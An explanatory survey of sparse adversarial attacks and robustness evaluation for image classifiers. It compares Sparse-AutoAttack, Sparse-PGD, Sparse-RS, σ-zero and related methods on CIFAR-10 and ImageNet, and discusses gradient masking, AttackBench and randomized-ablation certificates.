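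One version maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the three highest scores, then

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change this ratio, but it can flatten the cross-entropy loss. When the scores are large, the model gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the model still classified 79.7% of the images correctly under the cross-entropy version, compared with 41.2% under the DLR version.

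The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search with 5,000 queries and the predecessor of Sparse-RS.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with published defences. For all but one, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Each of its four attacks was much weaker than the best one on at least one model. The largest gap in robust accuracy was 89 points for the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR version of Auto-PGD.

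Different attacks can also succeed on different images against the same model. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Square Attack left 20.4% of the images correctly classified, the DLR version left 32.3%, and FAB fooled the model on none. The four attacks together left 18.5%, less than any one of them alone. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

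### What the sparse ensemble runs

Sparse-AutoAttack applies three attacks in this order:

1. Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, for 10,000 iterations.
2. Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient, also called the projected version, for 10,000 iterations.
3. Sparse-RS, for 10,000 queries.

The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Their order barely affects the final robust accuracy but does affect the running time. Zhong and Liu say they sorted the attacks by efficiency and success rate. In their measurements, the projected version was slightly faster and stronger on most models, which is a reason to run it first.

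Zhong and Liu left out AutoAttack's adaptive step size, momentum, DLR loss and targeted attacks, none of which had helped Sparse-PGD. Their ensemble also has no sparse equivalent of FAB. Auto-PGD's return to the best point deserves a separate test, since Zhong and Liu do not list it among the parts they tried. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* later found that keeping only improvements had by far the largest effect on its own attack.

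Zhong and Liu call the ensemble parameter-free, meaning users don't need to tune it, but its settings can still vary between papers. Their paper specifies the cross-entropy loss, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the released code with an adaptive loss that switches to the margin near the decision boundary. The latter paper also used different Sparse-RS settings for robust and ordinary models. Sparse-AutoAttack figures from different papers may therefore come from slightly different tests.

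Zhong and Liu also say that they designed the ensemble to need about as much computation as AutoAttack, but a count of passes through the model suggests that it needs more. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, an image that survives every attack takes the equivalent of about 70,000 forward passes under Sparse-AutoAttack, compared with roughly 11,000 to 13,000 under AutoAttack, depending on how many passes FAB needs per iteration.

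### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu tested models trained against l-infinity, l2 and l1 perturbations, using attacks that could change up to 20 pixels per image. The table gives the share of the 10,000 test images that each model still classified correctly. PORT is a training method that uses extra images from a generative model.

| Training | No attack | Unprojected | Projected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
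|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, generated data | 87.4% | 15.6% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| l-infinity, PORT | 84.6% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| l-infinity, decoupled KL loss | 92.2% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| l-infinity, diffusion data | 92.4% | 15.1% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| l2, helper examples | 90.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| l2, PORT | 89.8% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
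| l2, diffusion data | 95.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| l2, data augmentation | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 14.1% |
| l1, l1-APGD | 80.7% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| l1, Fast-EG-l1 | 76.2% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 16.8% |

Sparse-RS was the strongest single attack on all four l-infinity models, and one of the Sparse-PGD versions was the strongest on the other six. Robust accuracy under the ensemble was 0.8 to 1.8 points lower than under the best single attack on each model. The ensemble helps more when the alternative is using one attack on every model. Compared with the ensemble, Sparse-RS alone would have overstated robust accuracy by up to 8.1 points, unprojected Sparse-PGD by up to 10.3 and projected Sparse-PGD by up to 4.0.

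On the l-infinity PORT model, Sparse-RS left 850 of the 10,000 images correctly classified, the projected version left 910, and the ensemble left 670. So the two gradient attacks together broke 180 images that Sparse-RS had missed, and Sparse-RS and the unprojected version together broke 240 that the projected version had missed.

These figures do not separate the contribution of Sparse-RS from that of the unprojected version. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reruns the attacks on 2,000 test images and also reports the combined result of the two gradient versions. On the same PORT model, the projected version left 10.0% of the images unbroken, both gradient versions together 9.7%, Sparse-RS 9.2% and all three 7.6%. Sparse-RS therefore broke almost all the images that the projected version missed but another attack broke. About 42 images were broken only by Sparse-RS and about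 32 only by a gradient attack.

The same experiment helps show whether both versions of Sparse-PGD are worth running. Compared with the better version alone, running both lowered the result by at most 0.5 points on the five l-infinity models and by 0.6 to 1.0 points on the four l2 models. Since each version accounts for three sevenths of the maximum computation, a tester with limited time could drop the unprojected version on l-infinity models with little effect on the result.

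Part of the ensemble's gain over its best member may come from extra random attempts rather than from differences between the attacks. The experiment includes Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the newer attack that draws its proposals from the gradient. Repeating an early version of GRS with a second random seed lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points on every CIFAR-10 model except an easy case that was already near zero. This is about as much as Sparse-AutoAttack gains over its best member in the table. Neither paper reports the effect of a second run of Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS, so the small gains are weak evidence that the attacks complement each other, and the large differences between models are much stronger evidence.

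### The sAT model and gradient masking

The largest difference appears on sAT, a CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and Liu trained on examples generated by Sparse-PGD. It classifies 84.5% of the test images correctly without an attack. When attacks could change up to 20 pixels, accuracy fell to 75.9% under the projected version of Sparse-PGD, 75.3% under the unprojected version, and 36.2% under Sparse-RS. The full ensemble also reduced accuracy to 36.2%, so the gradient attacks added almost nothing.

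Sparse-RS therefore broke at least 3,910 images that the unprojected version had missed. Each of these images has an adversarial example within the budget that the gradient attack failed to find, despite its full access to the model. Testing with Sparse-PGD alone would have given more than twice the robust accuracy that the ensemble measured.

The non-convex set of allowed perturbations, which Zhong and Liu blame for the masking, cannot explain why gradient attacks fail so badly on sAT but not on the l1 and l2 models. The set depends only on the image and the budget, so it is the same for every CIFAR-10 model. Sparse-PGD uses the same projection on the l1 and l2 models, where it beats Sparse-RS. The non-convex set may still make gradient attacks weaker in general.

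The gradients differ between models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* stopped searches before step 1,000 and compared the change in margin that the gradient predicted for changing one pixel with the actual change. The table compares nine publicly available robust models with sAT and sTRADES, a second model trained with Sparse-PGD, using a loss that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

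| | Nine robust models | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual gain from adding a pixel | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual loss from removing a pixel | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| How often the gradient picks the best of the eight extreme colours | 26–36% | 13% | 11% |
| Success rate of gradient-guided swaps, relative to random swaps | 2.1 to 4.6 times | 0.9 times | 0.8 times |

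On sAT and sTRADES, pixels that the gradient ranks highly tend to be worse choices than those it ranks low, and the colours it selects are right no more often than chance (12.5%). This is gradient masking in the usual sense, and it comes from the trained model as well as the shape of the allowed set. Across twelve CIFAR-10 models, the gradient's ability to rank pixels for removal had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the gap between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS.

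Poor gradients do the most damage to an attack that accepts every step. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, the attacker may change 20, and any 10 useful ones are enough to fool the model. If the gradient carries no information and the attack moves to each new set of pixels regardless of the loss, each set succeeds with a probability of at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10}\approx 1.4\times10^{-8},$$

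or about once in 70 million steps. A random search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. It keeps each useful pixel it finds, so it never has to find all ten at once.

Accepting every step also weakens an attack when the gradients are informative. Making GRS accept every candidate raised robust accuracy from 4.6% to 26.1% on one l-infinity model and from 6.4% to 24.4% on one l2 model. The acceptance rule alone therefore cannot explain why masking appears on some models and not on others. The evidence better fits a combination of training that produces misleading gradients and an attack that cannot reject the resulting steps.

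GRS still beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES, even though none of the single-pixel measurements shows an advantage for the gradient. The reason remains unexplained, but the gradient may carry useful information that these measurements do not capture.

### When each attack is stronger

**Number of iterations.** On Zhong and Liu's ordinary, l-infinity, l2 and l1 models, Sparse-PGD led Sparse-RS by a large margin when both had fewer than about 1,000 iterations. On the l-infinity model, Sparse-RS overtook it later in the run. This comparison somewhat favours Sparse-PGD, because each of its iterations includes a backward pass and a query to Sparse-RS does not.

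**Sparsity budget.** When the budget is small, Sparse-RS is a stronger attack than Sparse-PGD on many models. Zhong and Liu attribute this to the smaller number of possible pixel sets, which makes an unguided search easier. The ImageNet results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* show the same trend. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images, first under the better version of Sparse-PGD and then under Sparse-RS.

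| ImageNet model | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.9% / 20.0% | 3.7% / 5.3% | 0.3% / 1.7% |
| Robust ResNet-18 (Salman) | 14.4% / 12.7% | 5.3% / 6.5% | 1.3% / 4.1% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Salman) | 27.2% / 19.8% | 10.5% / 9.5% | 4.5% / 5.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Wong) | 21.4% / 17.9% | 10.6% / 9.3% | 4.8% / 6.8% |
| Robust transformer (XCiT) | 48.0% / 51.2% | 30.5% / 40.3% | 15.8% / 34.0% |

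Sparse-RS was stronger on four of the five models with 20 pixels, but Sparse-PGD was stronger on all five with 100. Sparse-PGD overtook Sparse-RS between 20 and 50 pixels on two models and between 50 and 100 on two others, and it led at all three budgets on the transformer. Comparing the attacks at one budget is therefore not enough to tell which is better for a given model.

Zhong and Liu go further and write that Sparse-PGD outperforms Sparse-RS in all cases as the budget grows, but masked models are an exception. On one of them, an sAT model, Sparse-RS beat the better version of Sparse-PGD by 7 points with 5 pixels, 19 with 10, 30 with 15 and 52 with 30. At 30 pixels, Sparse-RS left 19.5% of the images correctly classified and Sparse-PGD left 72.0%. Larger budgets gave the random search many more sets of pixels that could fool the model, but misleading gradients kept Sparse-PGD from finding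 them.

Zhong and Liu found Sparse-PGD much stronger than Sparse-RS on ImageNet-100, and conclude that it scales better to large images. But they also raised the budget from 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 to 200 on ImageNet-100, which may explain part of its advantage. In the ImageNet table, where the budget stayed at 20 pixels, Sparse-RS was still stronger on most models, even though each image had 50,176 pixels rather than CIFAR-10's 1,024.

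Zhong and Liu's tests on CIFAR-100, with a limit of 10 changed pixels, largely repeated the CIFAR-10 pattern, in which Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on l-infinity models and Sparse-PGD on the others. On the l-infinity models, Sparse-RS left 6.3% to 12.3% of the images correctly classified, compared with 10.5% to 14.9% for the projected version of Sparse-PGD. On the two l1 models, Sparse-RS left 21.0% and 22.1%, and the better version of Sparse-PGD left 18.6% and 19.7%.

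The pattern has exceptions. An l-infinity XCiT transformer for CIFAR-10 kept 9.7% accuracy under the projected version and 16.3% under Sparse-RS. Training on sparse examples does not always produce masking either. On an ImageNet-100 model trained with PGD0, the projected version of Sparse-PGD left 1.8% of the images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 6.8%. On a traffic-sign model trained with Sparse-PGD, the two attacks left almost the same share, 88.6% and 88.4%, but they broke noticeably different images, so the ensemble left 85.4%.

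### Running time

Zhong and Liu timed the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 20 pixels, using the sTRADES model and one NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics card.

| Attack | Time |
|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 42 minutes |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 45 minutes |
| Sparse-RS | 59 minutes |
| SparseFool | 92 minutes |
| SAIF | 122 minutes |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 148 minutes |
| PGD0 | 750 minutes |

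The three parts of the ensemble take 146 minutes in total when run separately, so dropping broken images saved no time here. sTRADES is close to the worst case because more than 80% of the images survive both gradient attacks and go on to Sparse-RS. The saving should be much larger on weaker models, such as the l-infinity PORT model, where only 14.6% of the images remain after the unprojected version and at most 9.1% remain for Sparse-RS.

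*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so 10,000 iterations of Sparse-PGD take three times as much compute as 10,000 Sparse-RS queries. Yet Sparse-RS took longer to run, both in Zhong and Liu's test and in a test of three other CIFAR-10 models on a newer NVIDIA L40 card. In the L40 test, the projected version of Sparse-PGD took 117 to 172 seconds per 1,000 images, and the official Sparse-RS code took 277 to 423 seconds.

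Sparse-RS must therefore spend much of its time on work other than running the model, such as choosing and swapping pixels. A faster implementation could probably make many more queries in the same time. This matters because Zhong and Liu kept the limit at 10,000 queries partly because they considered a larger number impractical.

### What the ensemble misses

Sparse-RS had not converged after 10,000 queries, so the ensemble's robust accuracy is a loose upper bound on models where Sparse-RS finds most of the adversarial examples, such as sAT and sTRADES. These comparisons don't include a longer run of Sparse-RS, but a similar search, the early version of GRS, suggests how much one might matter. Running GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered robust accuracy from 34.2% to 32.1% on sAT and from 58.0% to 55.3% on sTRADES.

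GRS has beaten Sparse-AutoAttack on many models, with less than half the maximum number of passes, since Zhong and colleagues described the ensemble as the most powerful sparse attack in early 2025. In 13 tests on CIFAR-10, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. GRS was significantly stronger in seven of these tests. The ensemble was significantly stronger in one, on an l2 model where 6.4% of images survived GRS and 4.7% survived the ensemble. On the l-infinity PORT model, GRS broke nearly half of the images that had survived Sparse-AutoAttack.

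A fixed ensemble can also overlook weaknesses that are specific to one defence. For example, because the DLR loss is missing, a defender could multiply all of a model's scores by a large constant, which would leave every prediction unchanged but make the cross-entropy loss round to zero. Sparse-PGD would then have no gradient to follow, and Sparse-RS could not recognise an improvement if it used the same loss. An attacker who knew about the scaling could undo it by dividing the scores.

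Randomised defences, whose output changes from one query to the next, also require changes to the attacks. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to them by averaging 20 gradients per step and accepting a random-search change only if it lowered the average loss over 20 passes. Zhong and Liu describe no such adjustment for Sparse-AutoAttack, and a single comparison of scores is unreliable against a defence that randomly rescales them.

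Researchers have dealt with the same limit under other norms in two ways. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences, lists each model's best known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack result. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds the ensemble automatically from a pool of attacks, rather than using AutoAttack's four hand-picked ones. Either approach would suit sparse attacks, since the best combination varies so much between models.

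## Minimum-norm attacks and certified bounds as checks on the estimate

Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and the ensemble that combines them all search for an adversarial example within a fixed budget $k$. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest number of changes that makes the model misclassify an image. Both kinds of attack give only an upper bound on robustness, so neither shows how far its estimate is above the true value. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction.

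### One search for every budget

Let $k^*(x)$ be the smallest number of changes that makes the model misclassify image $x$, with $k^*(x)=0$ if the model is wrong before any attack. An adversarial example exists within budget $k$ exactly when $k^*(x)\le k$, so the true robust accuracy at any budget is

$$R(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[k^*(x_i)>k\big].$$

If the smallest adversarial perturbations of five images have sizes $k^*(x)$ of 0, 3, 8, 15 and 40, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 5, 40% at 10 and 20% at 20. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget, while a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget in one run. The size $d(x)$ that the attack finds is at least $k^*(x)$, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

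The curve also shows when an attack has failed. An attacker who may change every value can replace the image with a picture of something else, so measured robust accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples.

### How σ-zero removes changes

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *$\sigma$-zero*, replace the l0 count with a smooth function that has a useful gradient. For an image with $d$ features, their attack minimises

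$$\max\Big(f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{r\ne y}f_r(x+\delta),\,0\Big)+\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

while keeping $x+\delta$ a valid image. The first term is the margin, cut off at zero once the model makes a mistake. The second adds 1 while the model is still correct. The last term is the smooth count divided by $d$, which never exceeds 1, so no correctly classified image can score better than an adversarial example.

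With the default $\sigma=0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The smooth count is steep for small changes and almost flat for large ones, with a slope of about 0.07 at a change of 0.3 and 0.002 at a change of 1. Gradient descent on this term therefore shrinks small changes and barely affects large ones.

Shrinking a change does not make it exactly zero, so the attack also sets every change smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero. It starts with no perturbation, a step size $\eta$ of 1 and a threshold of 0.3, and repeats these steps:

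1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move $\delta$ against this gradient by $\eta$ and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change below $\tau$ to zero.
4. Reduce $\eta$, which falls towards zero along a cosine curve over the run.
5. Raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$ if the model misclassifies the image, and lower it by the same amount if not.
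6. If the perturbation succeeds with fewer changes than the best so far, save it.

Suppose $\eta=0.1$, $\tau=0.3$, and the model already misclassifies an image with three values changed by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.35. The margin term is zero, so only the smooth count has a gradient. After the division, the three gradient entries are about 0.06, 0.35 and 1, and the step reduces the changes to 0.894, 0.465 and 0.25. The last change is below the threshold, so the attack sets it to zero. If the model still misclassifies the image, the attack has found a perturbation with two changes and raises the threshold. Otherwise, the margin term becomes active again and pushes the image back towards misclassification.

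While the model is still correct, σ-zero's margin gradient can move any value, including those not yet changed. But a new change survives only if a single step takes it past the threshold, much as PGD0's projection removes small changes. σ-zero avoids PGD0's deadlock because it keeps lowering the threshold while the attack fails. With $\eta$ near 1, the threshold falls from 0.3 to zero in about 30 failed steps.

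Cinà and colleagues tested the attack's components on two CIFAR-10 models. Their table labels the models differently from the main results, but the figures match two models trained against l1 perturbations. On the first model, the full attack changed a median of 32 features. Without gradient normalisation the median was 65, and without the threshold it was 3,070 out of 3,072. Fixing the threshold at 0.3 left the median at 32 and lowered the success rate at 50 features by 1.4 percentage points, so adapting the threshold adds little here. Every version they tested keeps the smooth count, so the experiment doesn't measure that component's contribution, although Cinà and colleagues describe every component as essential.

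### Other minimum-norm attacks

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Each step takes a lot of computation. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) starts from the original image and takes gradient steps that need little computation, under a norm limit that it adjusts as it runs. It works for several norms and does not treat l0 specially. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) replaces the l0 norm with relaxations such as the $\ell_{1/2}$ norm, which do not force the smallest changes to exactly zero.

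Cinà and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 iterations. The table shows the median number of changed features. The Brendel-Bethge figures come from runs that started from a misclassified image chosen by the tester.

| Attacked model | PDPGD | FMN | Brendel-Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 27 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 63 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 55 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
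| CIFAR-10, l1-APGD | 75 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, Fast-EG-l1 | 66 | 34 | 22 | 20 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | not run | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer (XCiT) | not run | 58 | 31 | 23 |

The Brendel-Bethge attack came closest to σ-zero, but on the ImageNet ResNet-18 it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. When it had to find its own starting image, it often stopped before making useful progress. On the l-infinity model, it succeeded on only 14.7% of the images even with no limit on the number of changes, and 10.3% were misclassified before the attack began. A tester who looked at only one small budget could mistake this failure for robustness.

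With iterations cut to 100, σ-zero still had a 100% success rate on every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet model when perturbation size was unlimited, while FMN reached 80.7% on the l-infinity model. Median perturbation sizes don't show such differences. They also can't be used to compare attacks when a model misclassifies half the images without any perturbation, as on two ImageNet models, where the median was 0 for every attack.

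### σ-zero against Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS

For comparisons at a fixed budget, Cinà and colleagues use the budget only to stop σ-zero as soon as it finds a perturbation with few enough changes. On the l-infinity model, σ-zero succeeded by changing at most 24 features on 76.5% of the images in a minimum-norm run and on 77.1% with the early stop, so the single run was only 0.6 percentage points lower.

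They ran σ-zero and both versions of Sparse-PGD for 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS for 2,000 queries, then repeated most tests with 5,000 iterations and 10,000 queries. The next table shows robust accuracy at 24 and 50 features, calculated from the success rates of the longer CIFAR-10 runs.

| Training of the attacked model | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient | σ-zero |
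|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| l-infinity (Carmon) | 17.1% / 5.2% | 28.1% / 6.8% | 30.3% / 7.1% | 19.1% / 3.2% |
| l-infinity (Addepalli) | 23.4% / 8.5% | 34.1% / 9.6% | 31.4% / 7.1% | 22.3% / 4.1% |
| l-infinity (Xu) | 20.3% / 10.0% | 33.6% / 12.4% | 32.0% / 9.3% | 16.1% / 1.6% |
| l2 (Augustin) | 28.8% / 9.7% | 35.1% / 8.0% | 31.4% / 5.0% | 21.9% / 1.6% |
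| l2 (Engstrom) | 22.9% / 5.7% | 21.6% / 1.6% | 15.8% / 0.6% | 16.0% / 0.5% |
| l1-APGD | 61.6% / 41.7% | 65.4% / 34.5% | 62.7% / 28.0% | 59.0% / 24.0% |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 45.2% / 28.1% | 46.6% / 19.0% | 42.7% / 13.9% | 42.9% / 15.5% |

At 50 features, σ-zero was the strongest attack or tied for strongest on every model except Fast-EG-l1. At 24 features, it was the strongest on only four of the eight models. Cinà and colleagues write that σ-zero outperforms the competing attacks in 17 of 18 configurations. In the shorter runs, that count is correct at 50 features on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and at 100 or 150 features on ImageNet. At 24 features, another attack beat σ-zero on five of the twelve MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

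Sparse-RS improved most with more computation. On the Carmon model, increasing its queries from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered robust accuracy at 24 features from 27.5% to 17.1%. Increasing σ-zero's iterations from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered it only from 22.9% to 19.1%, so σ-zero had wrongly appeared stronger in the short runs.

σ-zero's advantage was clearest on ImageNet. With 100 features and the longer runs, it beat the best rival on all six models, by 0.7 to 11.1 percentage points. The robust transformer kept 22.7% accuracy under σ-zero and 33.8% under the better version of Sparse-PGD. In the short runs, σ-zero was also the fastest attack on the four CIFAR-10 models for which the main tables report times. It took 0.11 to 0.29 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 to 0.48 for Sparse-PGD and 0.28 to 0.37 for Sparse-RS.

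These tests compare σ-zero with each member of Sparse-AutoAttack separately, not with the full ensemble. On the Carmon model at 24 features, Sparse-RS alone beat σ-zero, so all three attacks together would have beaten it too. On ImageNet, the ensemble could match σ-zero only if its members succeeded on very different images. σ-zero would probably still do better there, because the ensemble gained little over its best member on CIFAR-10.

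The difference in units is a harder obstacle to comparing the attacks, because σ-zero's budgets count features and Sparse-AutoAttack's count pixels. The Fast-EG-l1 model seems to appear in both sets of tests, judging by its origin and its 76.2% accuracy without an attack. σ-zero left 15.5% of the images correctly classified at 50 features, and Sparse-AutoAttack left 16.8% at 20 pixels. The two budgets allow different perturbations, so we can't rank the attacks from these figures.

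Robust accuracy under σ-zero at 24 features is also a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at 24 pixels, because changing 24 features changes at most 24 pixels. The bound is loose because nothing in σ-zero favors changing all three channels of a pixel it has already changed.

None of the 18 models had been trained on sparse adversarial examples. Sparse-PGD did worst against models with that training, whose gradients point the wrong way, and random search produced most of the successful attacks on them. σ-zero depends on the same gradients, so its results on l-infinity, l2 and l1 models are weak evidence of how it would do against models trained on sparse examples. The claim for GRS, the gradient-guided search that beat Sparse-AutoAttack on many CIFAR-10 models, is better supported because those tests counted pixels, ran the full ensemble and included models trained with Sparse-PGD.

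### AttackBench

Researchers who present a new attack usually choose the competing attacks, settings and amount of computation themselves. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) instead ran 102 implementations of existing gradient attacks, all limited to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

To rank fixed-budget attacks alongside minimum-norm ones, the benchmark converts them into minimum-norm attacks by searching for the smallest budget that works. For l0 it starts at 100 features, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, it runs a binary search between them. The ten search steps share the 2,000 passes, so PGD0 gets only about 100 iterations at each budget, a severe handicap for an attack that testers normally run for hundreds.

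The benchmark scores attack $a$ by the area $A_a$ under its curve of robust accuracy against budget, up to the budget $k_0$ at which the best attack on each image has broken every image. With $\rho$ for accuracy before any attack and $A_*$ for the area under the curve of all attacks combined, the score is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho k_0-A_a}{\rho k_0-A_*}.$$

A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known perturbation on every image, and 0% means it found no adversarial examples within $k_0$. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero scored 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, PGD0 66.7% and PDPGD 39.3%. On four ImageNet models, σ-zero scored 99.8%, PDPGD 53.6% and PGD0 39.2%.

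These scores are weaker evidence for σ-zero than they appear. The quality of the combined curve depends on the attacks used to build it, and the six l0 implementations did not include Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS. *AttackBench* is also not an independent test, because several of its developers, including Antonio Emanuele Cinà, also developed σ-zero.

Its most useful finding for a tester may be how much an attack's score depends on the implementation. Two implementations of l1-APGD scored 90.9% and about 26% on the same CIFAR-10 models. The weaker one used all its passes on five random restarts, leaving none for smaller budgets.

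Croce and colleagues, who developed the rival attack Sparse-RS, published an older cross-check. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 50 features, Sparse-RS caused errors on 88.8% of the images, PDPGD on 87.2% and FMN on 77.6%. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against l2 perturbations, with a budget of 24 features, Sparse-RS reached 63.4%, PDPGD 46.4% and FMN 52.9%. PDPGD beat FMN in this ImageNet test, but FMN ranked above PDPGD on ImageNet in *AttackBench*. The ranking of the older gradient attacks evidently depends on the models and settings, so beating one of them is weak evidence for a new method.

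### A lower bound from randomly hidden pixels

If a certificate and an attack use the same model, images, budget and unit of counting, the true value lies between them:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) obtains the left side by building a new classifier from an ordinary base classifier. The new classifier hides all but $q$ randomly chosen pixels, runs the base classifier on the remaining pixels, and repeats this many times. It predicts the label that the base classifier returns most often.

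Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier returns class $i$ when it sees $q$ random pixels of $x$. Suppose an attacker changes at most $k$ of the image's $n$ pixels to produce $x'$. Whenever the random choice misses all the changed pixels, the base classifier receives exactly the same input for $x$ and $x'$ and returns the same label. Votes can differ only when the choice includes a changed pixel, and the probability of that is at most

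$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-k}{q}\bigg/\binom{n}{q}.$$

Therefore, no class probability can change by more than $\Delta$. If $p_i(x)-\Delta>\tfrac12$, class $i$ keeps its majority on every image that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ pixels, whatever colours the attacker picks.

Computing $p_i(x)$ exactly is infeasible, so Levine and Feizi estimate it. They use 1,000 random samples to find the leading class and 10,000 more to compute a lower bound on its probability with 95% confidence. The certificate is the largest $k$ for which the lower bound minus $\Delta$ is above one half. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit with $q=45$, $\Delta$ is 0.378 at $k=8$, so the base classifier must return the right class on more than 87.8% of the samples.

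The base classifier must be able to tell a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi encode a grey value $s$ as the pair $(s,1-s)$ and a hidden pixel as $(0,0)$, which no grey value produces. A concurrent method by Lee and co-authors replaced the hidden pixels with random values, so the classifier couldn't know which pixels were genuine. Its median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, against 8 for Levine and Feizi's ablation method.

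In the table, accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the new classifier gets right, and the last column gives the largest budget at which the classifier has a certificate for at least half of all test images.

| Data | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| | 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| | 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 25 | 68.4% | 6 pixels |
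| | 75 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| | 150 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 500 | 52.8% | 0 pixels |
| | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 pixels |

Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate but also makes it more likely that a changed pixel is kept. On CIFAR-10, ablation considerably reduces accuracy from the 93.0% that the same network reaches without it.

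The formula gives no certificate once $\Delta$ reaches one half, even if the base classifier never makes a mistake. With 75 of 1,024 pixels kept, $\Delta$ at 20 pixels is about 0.79, so this setting cannot certify any image against 20 changed pixels. To certify even one CIFAR-10 image at that budget, which the attack tests above use, the classifier could keep at most 34 pixels and would have to be right on more than 99% of the samples.

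Levine and Feizi also used the Pointwise attack on their own MNIST classifier that keeps 45 pixels. On 275 test images, the attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels. The certificate gives a median lower bound of 8 pixels, so this model's median should be between 8 and 31, although the lower bound comes from the full test set rather than the same 275 images. The figure of 31 is probably too high, since Sparse-RS later broke far more images than the Pointwise attack did on two other MNIST classifiers.

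The relevant gap is between 8 and 31 pixels. Levine and Feizi instead compare the certificate's 8 pixels with the roughly 9 that attacks need against unprotected MNIST networks, and argue from this that the certificate is tight. But those are different models, and an attack on one puts no upper bound on the robustness of another.

For the same reason, a certificate for an ablation classifier can't check the Sparse-AutoAttack figures for the CIFAR-10 models above. It applies to the majority vote that Levine and Feizi constructed, and those models do not classify by majority vote.

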